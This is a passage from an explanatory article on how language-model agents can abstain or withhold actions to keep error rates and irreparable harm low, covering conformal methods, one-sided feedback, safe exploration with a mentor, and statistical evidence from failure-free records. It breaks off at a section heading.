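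The dispute continues. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that later defenders of Rudner have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Levi's objection that only decisions about action, not belief, require value judgments. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they have to report their results.

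Jeffrey's division of labour suits a system that tracks an agent. The refund agent's confidence of 0.881 is high enough for a label but too low for a large payment. One stored number can serve both decisions, while a stored verdict of "reliable" could be right for only one of them. Atlas stores such a verdict when it adds a lesson to an agent's instructions at a confidence of 0.85. The lesson then applies to every later task, however serious a mistake there would be. Changing the number to reflect the stakes would also make the record misleading. If the shop lowered 0.881 to 0.80 before large payments and about 88% of them turned out to be right, the agent would look underconfident even though its original estimate was accurate.

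Rudner's argument still applies to how the operator produces the number. The operator has to choose which past cases to group together, which prior to use and when to stop collecting evidence, and it makes sense to take more care over these choices before the agent makes a large payment than before it applies a label. The argument also applies when the agent has to make a plain statement. If it tells a customer "you will get this money back", the customer may spend the money on rent, and the shop's threshold did not account for that cost.

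## Keeping the error rate under a limit by withholding outputs

Setting a threshold based on the harm from mistakes requires an estimate of that harm. Many operators instead have to keep the error rate under a limit, such as a contract that allows at most 5% of an agent's answers to be wrong. The agent can meet the limit by giving only the answers it is most confident in and withholding the rest. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

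### Trading coverage for fewer errors

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured this trade-off on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, looked at up to 18 frames from each video, chose an answer and stated its confidence. The system withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below a cut-off.

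| Confidence cut-off | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.625 | 87.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

The cut-off of 0.71 withheld 105 answers, of which 52 were wrong and 53 were right. Raising it to 0.83 changed almost nothing, because the model's stated confidence took only a few round values, such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The last row has only one error in 52 answers, so the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 0.3% to 10%.

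How many outputs an agent must withhold to meet an error limit depends on its discrimination, or how well its confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The hypothetical agent A gives every refund a confidence of 0.90, so it can only act on all of them or none. Agent C could withhold the ten refunds to which it gives 0.60 and make no errors on the other 30.

### Setting the cut-off from past outcomes

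Suppose the shop has a limit of 5% and a record of 400 refunds, each with the agent's confidence and a checked outcome. It is safer to require an upper bound on the error rate to be below 5% than to pick the lowest cut-off with a past error rate below 5%, because a search through many cut-offs tends to find one whose past error rate was low by chance. If 200 refunds lie above a cut-off and 4 of them were wrong, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 4.5%, so the cut-off qualifies. If the shop compares 15 cut-offs and divides the 5% risk of a false conclusion equally among them, the bound rises to 6.4% and the same cut-off fails. Learn then Test is an established method that makes this kind of correction.

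Conformal risk control is less strict. In its basic form, it picks the most permissive cut-off that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers released}+1}{n+1}\le 0.05$$

where n is the number of past cases, including those the agent would have withheld. The extra 1 treats the next case as an error in advance. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, the chance that the agent acts on it and gets it wrong is then at most 5%. This guarantee is an average over many possible records, so a shop with an unlucky record can end up with a cut-off that is too permissive.

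The basic formula also limits errors as a share of all cases, including those where the agent abstains. With 400 past refunds, it allows 19 wrong ones whether the agent acted on 380 (a selective risk of 5%) or on 100 (19%). A simulation in *Conformal Selective Acting* shows the same problem with another method. At a limit of 10%, wrong answers made up 4.2% of all cases but 14.7% of the released ones.

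### Guarantees over a sample, over the long run and at every moment

Learn then Test and conformal risk control set a cut-off once, using a fixed sample, and their guarantees hold only if future cases resemble the past ones.

Other methods keep adjusting the cut-off and guarantee a long-run average error rate. A simple version for a 5% limit raises the cut-off by 0.019 after each wrong answer and lowers it by 0.001 after each right one. The steps cancel out when one answer in 20 is wrong. The agent stops answering once the cut-off exceeds 1, which limits how far errors can push it up. So if the cut-off starts at 0, the number of errors in n released answers is at most about 0.05n + 51, even if the questions change. This allows an error rate of about 10% over the first 1,000 answers and 5.5% over the first 10,000.

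Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, developed a long-run method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer the agent gives. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 15,000 simulated questions about text passages, with a limit of 10%. The running error rate fell to about 11%, compared with 19% when the model answered everything. The formal guarantee is much looser. With 30,000 questions and 1,000 candidate cut-offs, it allows the error rate to exceed the limit by about 7.5 percentage points at 95% assurance, and by more if the agent withholds some answers.

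An operator whose contract applies from the first week needs a guarantee that holds at every moment of the deployment, not just a long-run average. *Conformal Selective Acting* gives the example of a hospital with a privately hosted clinical assistant, updated weekly. A rule-based check flags answers with wrong doses, contraindicated drugs or faulty guideline citations, and the contract allows at most 5% of released answers to be flagged. An early cluster of failures would breach the contract, and the hospital can't pool its data with other hospitals, so the guarantee has to hold for this one deployment.

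### How Conformal Selective Acting certifies a cut-off

The method works as follows:

1. The model answers each question five times. The system takes the majority answer and converts the level of agreement into a confidence score, using earlier data.
2. The system compares the score with 15 candidate cut-offs, which stay fixed.
3. Each cut-off has its own e-process, the balance of a bettor who wagers against the hypothesis that the cut-off lets through too many errors. It starts at 1 and changes only when an answer scores above that cut-off.
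4. When a balance reaches a set level, the system certifies that cut-off.
5. For the next question, the system uses the most permissive certified cut-off. If it has certified none, it withholds the answer.

If the bettor's stake is b, an answer that passes the check multiplies the balance by 1 + 0.05b, and one that fails multiplies it by 1 − 0.95b. These odds are fair if exactly 5% of answers fail and unfavourable if more do. By Ville's inequality, the balance for an unsafe cut-off therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The system sets b from earlier results and caps it at about 0.53. At the cap, a pass adds 2.6% to the balance and a failure halves it, so one failure cancels about 27 passes.

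Certification takes time because each answer carries little information. If 2% of the answers above a cut-off are really wrong, the best possible bets raise the logarithm of the balance by an average of

$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.05}+0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.95}\approx 0.012$$

per answer. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Reaching 20 takes ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, or roughly 250 answers. If 15 cut-offs share the 5% risk of a false certificate, each must reach 300, which takes 5.7 nats.

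| True error rate above the cut-off | Nats per answer | Answers needed, one cut-off | Answers needed, 15 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.051 | 60 | 110 |
| 1% | 0.025 | 120 | 230 |
| 2% | 0.012 | 250 | 470 |
| 3% | 0.005 | 610 | 1,200 |
| 4% | 0.001 | 2,700 | 5,100 |

The system needs somewhat more answers than this because it has to find good stakes as it goes. If only half of the questions score above the cut-off, it needs twice as many questions as answers. The hospital could collect some of this evidence in a trial period before launch.

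The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The model and its scoring may learn from earlier answers but must not change while the system scores and checks the current one. A stricter cut-off must be at least as safe as a more permissive one. A certified cut-off must also stay safe when the hospital updates the model. If it might not, the system can revoke all certificates at fixed intervals, but after each revocation it needs about 100 to 400 questions to certify a cut-off again. Even when the assumptions hold, the guaranteed limit is 5% plus an allowance that shrinks with the square root of the number of released answers. Some allowance is unavoidable because one failure in the first three released answers is already an error rate of 33%.

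### What the experiments support

The researchers replayed eight question sets at six limits from 5% to 30%, with ten random orders each. In these 480 runs, the selective risk never exceeded the limit once counting began. Five methods that adjusted the cut-off without such a guarantee, or didn't abstain at all, exceeded the limit in most settings. The table shows results for the four medical sets and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

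| Question set | Error rate without abstention | Lowest limit at which the system released anything | Coverage at that limit | Selective risk at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 31.5% | 15% | 29.4% | 11.4% |
| PubMedQA | 23.9% | 20% | 63.5% | 15.1% |
| MedNLI | 21.0% | 10% | 19.4% | 6.5% |
| HEAD-QA | 26.0% | 20% | 62.2% | 16.2% |
| GSM8K | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% |

With the hospital's 5% limit, the system would have released nothing on any of the medical sets. The models tested were small specialist models, and a stronger model would make a 5% limit more practical. In live tests where the models were retrained between rounds, Med42-8B, the model family in the hospital example, answered 52% of MedQA questions at a 25% limit. On HEAD-QA, it answered no questions at a 25% limit and 91% at a 30% limit, which was above its error rate when it answered every question.

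The 480 runs without a violation are weaker evidence than they seem that the method controls risk at every moment. The researchers started counting violations only after 500 released answers, so the tests can't show how often failures cluster early. Each run also repeated the same 565 to 2,880 questions thirty times in shuffled order. In a live test on maths problems with a 40% limit, the running error rate reached 57.7% after the 500th release in at least one repetition, but this didn't count as a violation because it was within the allowance.

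The limit also applies only to errors that the verifier can detect. An answer can pass all of the hospital's rules about doses and citations and still overlook the patient's main problem. If the rules catch 60% of harmful answers and never flag a good one, then when they flag 5% of answers, 8.3% are harmful. The researchers reversed up to 20% of the verifier's verdicts at random, and the selective risk stayed below the limit while coverage fell from 60% to 35%. That test doesn't cover errors that the rules always miss.

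### When withheld cases teach nothing

The hospital can check a withheld answer because its rules need only the answer's text. The shop may not learn whether a refund was right until it has paid it, so an agent that withholds refunds gets no feedback on them. The models that declined coding contracts likewise got no feedback on those contracts.

Suppose the agent's true success rate on warranty claims is 0.95. It starts with an estimate of 0.90, based on a prior worth two cases, and acts only while the estimate is at least 0.80. If the first claim fails, the estimate drops to 0.60 and the agent stops acting, so it gets no further outcomes that could correct the estimate. Under this rule, the agent has a 17% chance of stopping permanently, usually because of a failure in the first three claims. An estimate that is too high tends to be corrected, because the agent keeps acting and its failures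 bring the estimate down.

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same trap in systems where a fast component decides which actions a slower one carries out. The simple long-run rule above can also create this trap. Once errors push the cut-off above every confidence score, the agent stops answering and the cut-off never comes down.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) formalized the problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. Their learner accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on those it accepts, like a checker who can't tell whether an apple is good without tasting it. *Strategic Apple Tasting*, by Harris, Podimata and Wu, gives lending and hiring as examples. In lending, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

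*Apple Tasting* (2023) shows how one-sided feedback affects the number of mistakes a learner makes when one of the rules it is considering is always right. With full feedback, the expected number of mistakes either stays below a fixed number or grows in proportion to the number of cases. With one-sided feedback, it can also grow in proportion to the square root of the number of cases, in which case a hundred times as many cases lead to ten times as many mistakes.

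One-sided feedback also distorts evaluation. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court sees whether defendants reoffend only if a judge releases them. In a case the paper constructs, everyone the model accepts turns out well, so retraining on those outcomes drives the model to the most extreme setting allowed. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that evaluators usually have only data collected under the decision system they want to improve.

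The shop's error rate on accepted cases is therefore a poor guide to its error rate at a lower cut-off. If the agent acts on 60% of refunds and gets 5% of those wrong, its error rate if it acted on every refund could be anywhere from 3% to 43%, depending on how many of the withheld 40% it would get wrong. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the average of the worst losses and identifies which further outcomes would narrow them most.

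### Audits and trial actions

The most direct remedy is to audit some of the withheld cases. If a person checks 50 randomly chosen refunds from the withheld 40% and finds that the agent would have got 10 wrong, the estimated error rate on all refunds is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. The audit rate must not depend on the agent's confidence. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* makes this a condition, because otherwise the lowest-scoring cases could still go unchecked.

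Audits can also remove the need to run a verifier on every output. *Conformal Selective Acting* includes a version that checks a random fraction of outputs and gives each check proportionally more weight. On maths problems with an error limit of 40%, checking one output in ten delayed the first certificate from about 70 questions to about 705. Coverage fell from 93% to 47%, and the number of repetitions that exceeded the limit rose from 1 to 6 out of 20. The theory predicted the delay, but the extra violations suggest that operators should be cautious about checking so few outputs.

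Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to learn what would have happened otherwise. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose doctors couldn't observe whether they would have recovered, because of how they were treated. It uses experts' guesses for these patients and observed outcomes for the others. It also describes an older approach that uses differences between human decision-makers. If a lenient reviewer approves refunds that a strict one would withhold, the outcomes of those refunds are evidence about the cases the strict reviewer withholds.

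If an agent can learn the outcome only by acting, it can occasionally act even when its confidence is below the cut-off. For the agent locked out of warranty claims after one failure, three successes in a row would bring the estimate back to 0.80. The shop could allow such trials on €10 claims, where a mistake costs little, but they are unsafe when an error can't be repaired.

Lee and colleagues build trials into their method by drawing the cut-off at random for each question, favoring those that perform better. One user rating can then inform many cut-offs. If the confidence is 0.85 and the system answers, the rating applies to every cut-off up to 0.85, because all of them would have released the same answer. If the system withholds the answer, it learns nothing about whether the answer was right. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that when a perfect rule exists, a system can learn from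 such one-sided feedback without random choices, although nearly all earlier methods used them.

### Cut-offs when the inputs change

A cut-off chosen on one kind of case can fail on another. *Conformal Selective Acting* reordered the MedQA questions by difficulty and similar criteria. Learn then Test exceeded a 20% error limit in all ten repetitions of the reordered tests. The paper's own method never exceeded its limit in 16 such tests with two question sets, but it released no answers in nine of them.

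Ortiz tested the model with less evidence by removing two thirds of each video's frames, which left six. With the cut-off still at 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while selective risk barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and the average fell by only 3%. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in average confidence that the model's confidence doesn't show when it lacks evidence.

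That comparison is too harsh, because many questions remain answerable from six frames. Without a cut-off, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, and average confidence fell by roughly as much, about 3 percentage points. The cut-off kept the selective risk under the limit in this test, although with 161 answers the true risk could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%.

A separate test supports Ortiz's concern better. When the model was given frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability it gave to its chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. An operator who expects poorer inputs should therefore check outcomes on them before relying on an old cut-off.

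A method that meets its error limit overall can still exceed it on one kind of case. Lee and colleagues set a limit of 10% and mixed easy and hard trivia questions in different proportions. When a fifth of the questions came from the hard set, GPT-5.4 was wrong on 7% of the questions it answered. Across the mixtures, its error rate on answered questions was about 16% to 21% for the hard set and 5% to 7% for the easy set. An operator that must meet the same limit for each group of customers therefore needs a separate record and cut-off for each group.

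### Stopping a run midway

An operator can also withhold the rest of a long run once it seems likely to fail. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate for this from simple warning signs, such as a tool error or a repeated action. A search through past runs combines these signs into a few readable rules, such as a repeated action together with a failed tool call. At each step, the gate gives a warning if any rule applies.

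The warnings then update a betting balance, which the researchers set to grow when more than about 78% of steps produce warnings, halfway between the typical rates for successful and failing runs. A step with a warning multiplies the balance by about 1.07, and a step without one multiplies it by 0.77. The gate stops the run when the balance reaches 100, so a run with a warning at every step ends after 73 steps. The guarantees assume that new successful runs resemble past successful ones and new failing runs resemble past failing ones, so a new version of the agent would need new data.

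Chen and colleagues learned the rules from 180 runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, and tested them on 120 others. The agent used a small model, Ministral 3 8B, and solved only 22 of the 120 tasks. The gate stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that the model reads and writes).

This is weak evidence that the gate can detect failure. Most runs failed, so stopping 32 at random would have caught about 26 failures, and the difference between that and the gate's 29 could be chance. The saving of about 24% in tokens per solved task is still useful, but the operator loses about one solved task in seven, which may be acceptable when the agent can try again later.

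## Abstaining when one error cannot be repaired

The shop can let the agent take trial actions on €10 warranty claims, but not on tasks where a single mistake could ruin the business. Suppose the agent can also edit the shop's customer database, and one wrong command would erase the only copy. That error is irreparable, because later correct commands cannot bring the data back.

### Why trial and error needs recoverable mistakes

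Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every kind of action and keep the ones that work. Researchers judge them by regret, the gap between what the algorithm earned and what better choices would have earned. Usually the guarantee is that average regret per case shrinks to zero as cases accumulate. An algorithm can meet it after a terrible start if the early losses are limited, because those losses are averaged over more and more cases. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory therefore assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Some models build this in by assuming that actions have no lasting effect, and others by giving the agent a fresh start after each attempt.

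A low average error rate isn't enough to make an agent safe when a single error can't be repaired. If each database command has a 0.1% chance of erasing everything, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 commands safely, and a 0.7% chance of getting through 5,000. To keep the total risk low, the risk per command has to shrink as the number of commands grows.

An agent that tries commands to find out which are dangerous may cause the irreparable harm it is trying to avoid. If it can learn only by acting, it cannot tell whether an untried action would be excellent or disastrous. It needs something else to rely on, such as a default that is known to be safe or a person who can answer questions.

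### Acting or abstaining without help

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has a safe default but cannot ask for help. They represent each case as a list of n numbers, and for each one the agent either acts or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent finds out what acting earns in a given case only if it acts.

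The agent starts with a way of handling cases that earns a positive amount on the most familiar case, which the model places at the origin. The reward for acting, r(x), can change only gradually as cases become less similar:

$$|r(x)-r(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two cases, and L limits how fast the reward can change with distance, so the possible loss grows as cases become less familiar. If L is 1 and the reward for acting is 1 in the familiar case, the reward at a distance of 5 can't be less than −4, but at a distance of 100 it could be −99.

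Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent has to take this distance into account. Suppose the reward is 1 − L‖x‖, and extremely unfamiliar cases are common enough to make the average distance infinite, as in a Cauchy distribution. An agent that acts on its first case, whatever it is, has an expected loss of L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite. Waiting for a fixed number of cases before acting doesn't help, and neither does acting only with some fixed probability. Standard algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every action.

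They also prove that caution can't always make the average regret per case disappear. Suppose the agent faces 100 cases, each at a distance of 100, and L is 1. Acting always earns 1 in a harmless world and −99 in a dangerous one, and the agent can't tell which world it is in until it acts. Never acting gives up 100 in the harmless world, while acting even once loses at least 99 in the dangerous one. If both worlds are equally likely, every strategy falls short of the best possible result by at least 49.5 on average. With T cases at distance T, the shortfall grows linearly with T, so the average per case doesn't shrink to zero.

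In this model, whether an error can be repaired depends on the number of cases. A loss of 99 cancels the gains from 99 good actions, so an agent that suffers one can at best break even over 100 cases but can still come out ahead over 10,000. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this limitation. The loss of the shop's database, by contrast, would be permanent however long the agent kept working.

### Acting only near familiar cases

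Between these two extremes, an agent can learn safely by testing only cases where a mistake would be affordable. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does this as follows:

1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar case, where T is the number of cases to come, and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the ball into small cubes.
3. It acts on cases in each cube and tracks the average reward. If even the upper error bound on that reward, with an allowance for variation inside the cube, falls below zero, it abstains in that cube from then on.

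The agent therefore doesn't abstain in a cube inside the ball just because the cube is untested. This risk is tolerable because the ball is small. With 100,000 cases to come, its radius is 11.5, so if L is 1, no single mistake can cause a loss much greater than 11.5.

Up to a constant factor, the average regret per case is at most

$$T^{-1/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1}+P(\lVert x\rVert\ge\ln T)$$

The last term is the share of cases outside the ball. Both terms shrink to zero if the cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but the first shrinks very slowly when n is large. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 1,000 cases when one number describes each case, and 10¹² when ten numbers do. The logarithm increases the number of cases needed. The algorithm also requires L and the amount of noise in the rewards as inputs.

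Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 cases, each described by a single number. When acting always earned 1, the cautious algorithm and a standard exploring algorithm both did well. When the reward fell with distance and extreme cases were common, the exploring algorithm did very badly, while the cautious one learned where to act. In that setting, an agent that always abstained avoided every catastrophe but gave up an average reward of about 0.28 per case, or 140,000 over the longest runs.

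The cautious algorithm never tests anything outside the ball, so it can't learn whether its way of handling cases works there too. With 500,000 cases and the Cauchy distribution, about 5% of cases fall outside, and the agent gets no gains from them, even if every one would have gone well. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in one cube could justify extending the trusted region around it, but their algorithm doesn't do this. Their model also assumes that abstaining is harmless, which is false when an agent sees a theft in progress and leaves the account open.

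### Asking a mentor

Some of these limits no longer apply when the agent can ask a person questions, because it can then learn about a dangerous action without trying it. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current case. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The product of these probabilities over all cases is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

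For these answers to be useful elsewhere, copying what the mentor did in a similar case has to be almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in case x, and π(x) is the mentor's action there, the condition is

$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The paper calls this local generalization. Even when it holds, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of cases can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although its mentor never would. The proof splits the cases into many small groups, each with its own right action, so an answer about one group doesn't help the agent with the others. Suppose a million cases fall into 10,000 groups, and the agent has asked about hardly any of them. It guesses wrong about half the time. If L is 1, each wrong guess has an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in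 40,000, but over half a million wrong guesses, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 270,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the rule from the mentor's answers, including answers to questions asked at random. The agent normally follows the learned rule, but it asks the mentor when the rule recommends an action that the mentor has never chosen in a sufficiently similar case. As the number of cases grows, the agent's added risk of catastrophe and the share of cases in which it asks both approach zero.

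This guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the shop's reviewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of erasing the database with each command, an agent that copies the reviewer perfectly has a 37% chance of running 10,000 commands without erasing it. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up an application if no such mentor exists. The theory also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed rule. A tired reviewer who once approves a command they would normally refuse could lead the agent to repeat that mistake in similar cases.

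An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve little. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that much the same method also obtains nearly as much reward as the mentor would, even if the agent can never return to an earlier situation. Because the agent never observes the risks, its safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. For the proof, they choose definitions that measure how far the agent drifts from the situations the mentor would have reached.

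The number of questions the agent asks grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of cases and n is how many numbers describe each case. Ignoring constants, an agent facing a million cases would ask for help in about 3% of them if n is 1, 53% if n is 10, and 93% if n is 100. These figures are for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of past cases would considerably reduce the need for help. They also describe a method by Kosoy (2019) that can eventually outperform a mediocre mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That method assumes a finite number of situations, but a deployed agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice.

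### Measuring familiarity for a language agent

Whether an agent acts alone near familiar cases or asks about unfamiliar ones, it has to measure how similar two cases are. For a language-model agent, a case consists of messages, files and tool results. Software can convert these into numbers and calculate the distance between cases, but "delete the test database" and "delete the live database" are almost the same text with very different consequences.

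The distance measure has to reflect consequences. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, if the risk of cancer jumped when a spot on an X-ray reached 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as dissimilar. Building such a measure requires knowing where the risk jumps, which is often what the agent needs to find out. Their algorithm can run without information about how the measure was built, but it needs exact distances to earlier questions. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still an open problem, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

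An operator can avoid part of the problem by classifying actions instead of cases. The shop could list the tool calls that nobody can undo, such as permanent deletions, and require a person's approval for each one. The agent then doesn't have to judge similarity, although this won't prevent harm that builds up from several steps that each look harmless. Backing up the database is better still, because it turns an irreparable error into an expensive one that the shop can weigh against the gains.

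### What a record without failures can prove

The shop may want to drop these approvals after the agent has worked for a year without a disaster. That record is weak evidence about rare events, because by the rule of three, n cases without a failure only put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. For example, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a fatality rate, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. Strigini (2021) calculates that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour.

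Engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road, and a Bayesian prior can include that knowledge. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and when the record contains few or no failures, arbitrary details of the prior can decide the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the car meets its design target. Of all the priors that fit that statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car after the test.

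Let a be the engineer's confidence that the failure rate is at most the target ε, and let p be the higher rate that the test has to rule out. The least favourable prior puts probability a on ε itself, the worst rate that meets the target. It puts the rest just above p, where an unsafe car is most likely to produce a clean record. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

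$$\frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-a)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this to 0.95 gives the distance required:

$$n\approx\frac{\ln\!\big(19\,(1-a)/a\big)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the design target is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the test has to show only that the car is as safe as a human driver. The researchers give the results for 10% and 90%, and the other two results follow from the formula.

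| Confidence before the test that the car meets its target | Miles without a fatality needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Good prior grounds for trust can therefore replace hundreds of millions of miles of testing. The danger is that an engineer who starts out confident enough needs no test at all, as the last row shows. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders of how wrong such assessments can be. A clean record also can't support any claim stronger than the design target, because the engineer has given no reason to believe the rate is lower.

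With 90% prior confidence, a single fatality raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The method assumes a floor for the failure rate, the lowest that any car could achieve, which the example sets at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. After a fatality, the least favourable prior puts the safe car at this floor, where fatalities hardly ever happen, so the fatality counts heavily against the car being safe. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² reduces the requirement to about 0.9 billion miles.

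Updates also weaken a clean record. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles and the company installs a new one. If the engineer is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the engineer is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. Those 170 million miles are more than the old version needed in total, because the engineer had 90% confidence in the old design but has only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse. Companies often update AI agents, and after changing the model they will rarely have good reason to be 99% confident that no rare failure has become more likely.

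The same caution applies when an agent moves to different work, because failure rates can depend on conditions. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how well machine-learning components perform, therefore calculates separate guarantees for each situation.

### Extending use in stages

Doubt about a safety analysis can matter more than the risk calculated in it. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which an analysis puts the chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the possible error in the analysis. Safe operation under strict monitoring gradually reduces that doubt.

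*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to deploy a new system while keeping the risk acceptable throughout. The system starts on a small scale, and its safe operation provides the evidence for extending its use.

A simplified calculation shows how fast use can grow. Suppose the shop is 90% confident that its agent never makes an irreparable error, and knows nothing about the error rate q if that is wrong. After n tasks without such an error, the chance of at least one in the next m tasks is at most

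$$\max_q\ \frac{0.1\,(1-q)^n\,[1-(1-q)^m]}{0.9+0.1\,(1-q)^n}$$

For long records, this limit depends only on the ratio of m to n.

| New tasks in the next stage, compared with all tasks so far | Highest chance of an irreparable error in that stage |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 0.4% |
| As many | 2.6% |
| Nine times as many | 7.1% |

Doubling the total at each stage therefore leaves the same 2.6% limit on the risk, whether the agent has done 1,000 tasks or a million. To keep the limit at 1 in 10,000, the shop could add only about 0.25% to the total at each stage. Better grounds for trust before launch help far more. If the shop starts with 99.9% confidence, the limit for doubling falls to about 0.025%.

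The first stage has no clean record to rely on, so its limit is the full 10%, even for a single task. The shop should run that stage on a copy of the database, where errors do no harm. When planning later stages, it should also count tasks across all copies of the agent, because those copies share the same flaws. Strigini (2023) likewise presents gradual deployment as a way to contain the risk for a whole fleet.

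### Missing details and misleading clean runs

These calculations assume that the record contains everything relevant about each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine records that include the number of failures but not their types. Their example is a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none.

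Ignoring the kind of failure makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can make a large difference after one failure. If the analysis ignores the kind, more clean operation will restore the lost confidence. But if the engineer knows the kind and has set a floor only for the total failure rate, confidence can fall to zero and never recover. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor then never fails in this way, so one such failure proves that the monitor isn't good. With a separate floor for each kind, confidence can recover, but in one example it took about a thousand times as many clean decisions as when the kind was ignored.

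An analysis that uses the least favourable prior can therefore still be too optimistic, because that prior is least favourable only for the data and model in use. When the kinds of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest result. The shop can avoid the problem by recording what went wrong each time.

Even that record may contain mistakes, because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes the car doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad's analysis doesn't account for such mistakes.

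Long clean runs can also mislead when outcomes aren't independent. Salako and Muhammad calculated the lowest justifiable confidence for an engineer who has some doubt about independence. As clean decisions accumulated, it rose at first, then fell towards zero. Even an unsafe system can go a long time without failing if conditions stay easy, so a very long clean run may be due more to the conditions than to the system's safety. The shop's agent could make thousands of routine edits to the database without ever receiving the ambiguous request that would lead it to erase everything.

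## Whether language-model agents abstain when they should

An agent can follow a rule for abstaining only if its decisions depend on how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. Researchers have tested this with exam questions, where abstaining means saying "I don't know", and more recently with agents that can send money or delete records.

### Responses to a stated penalty

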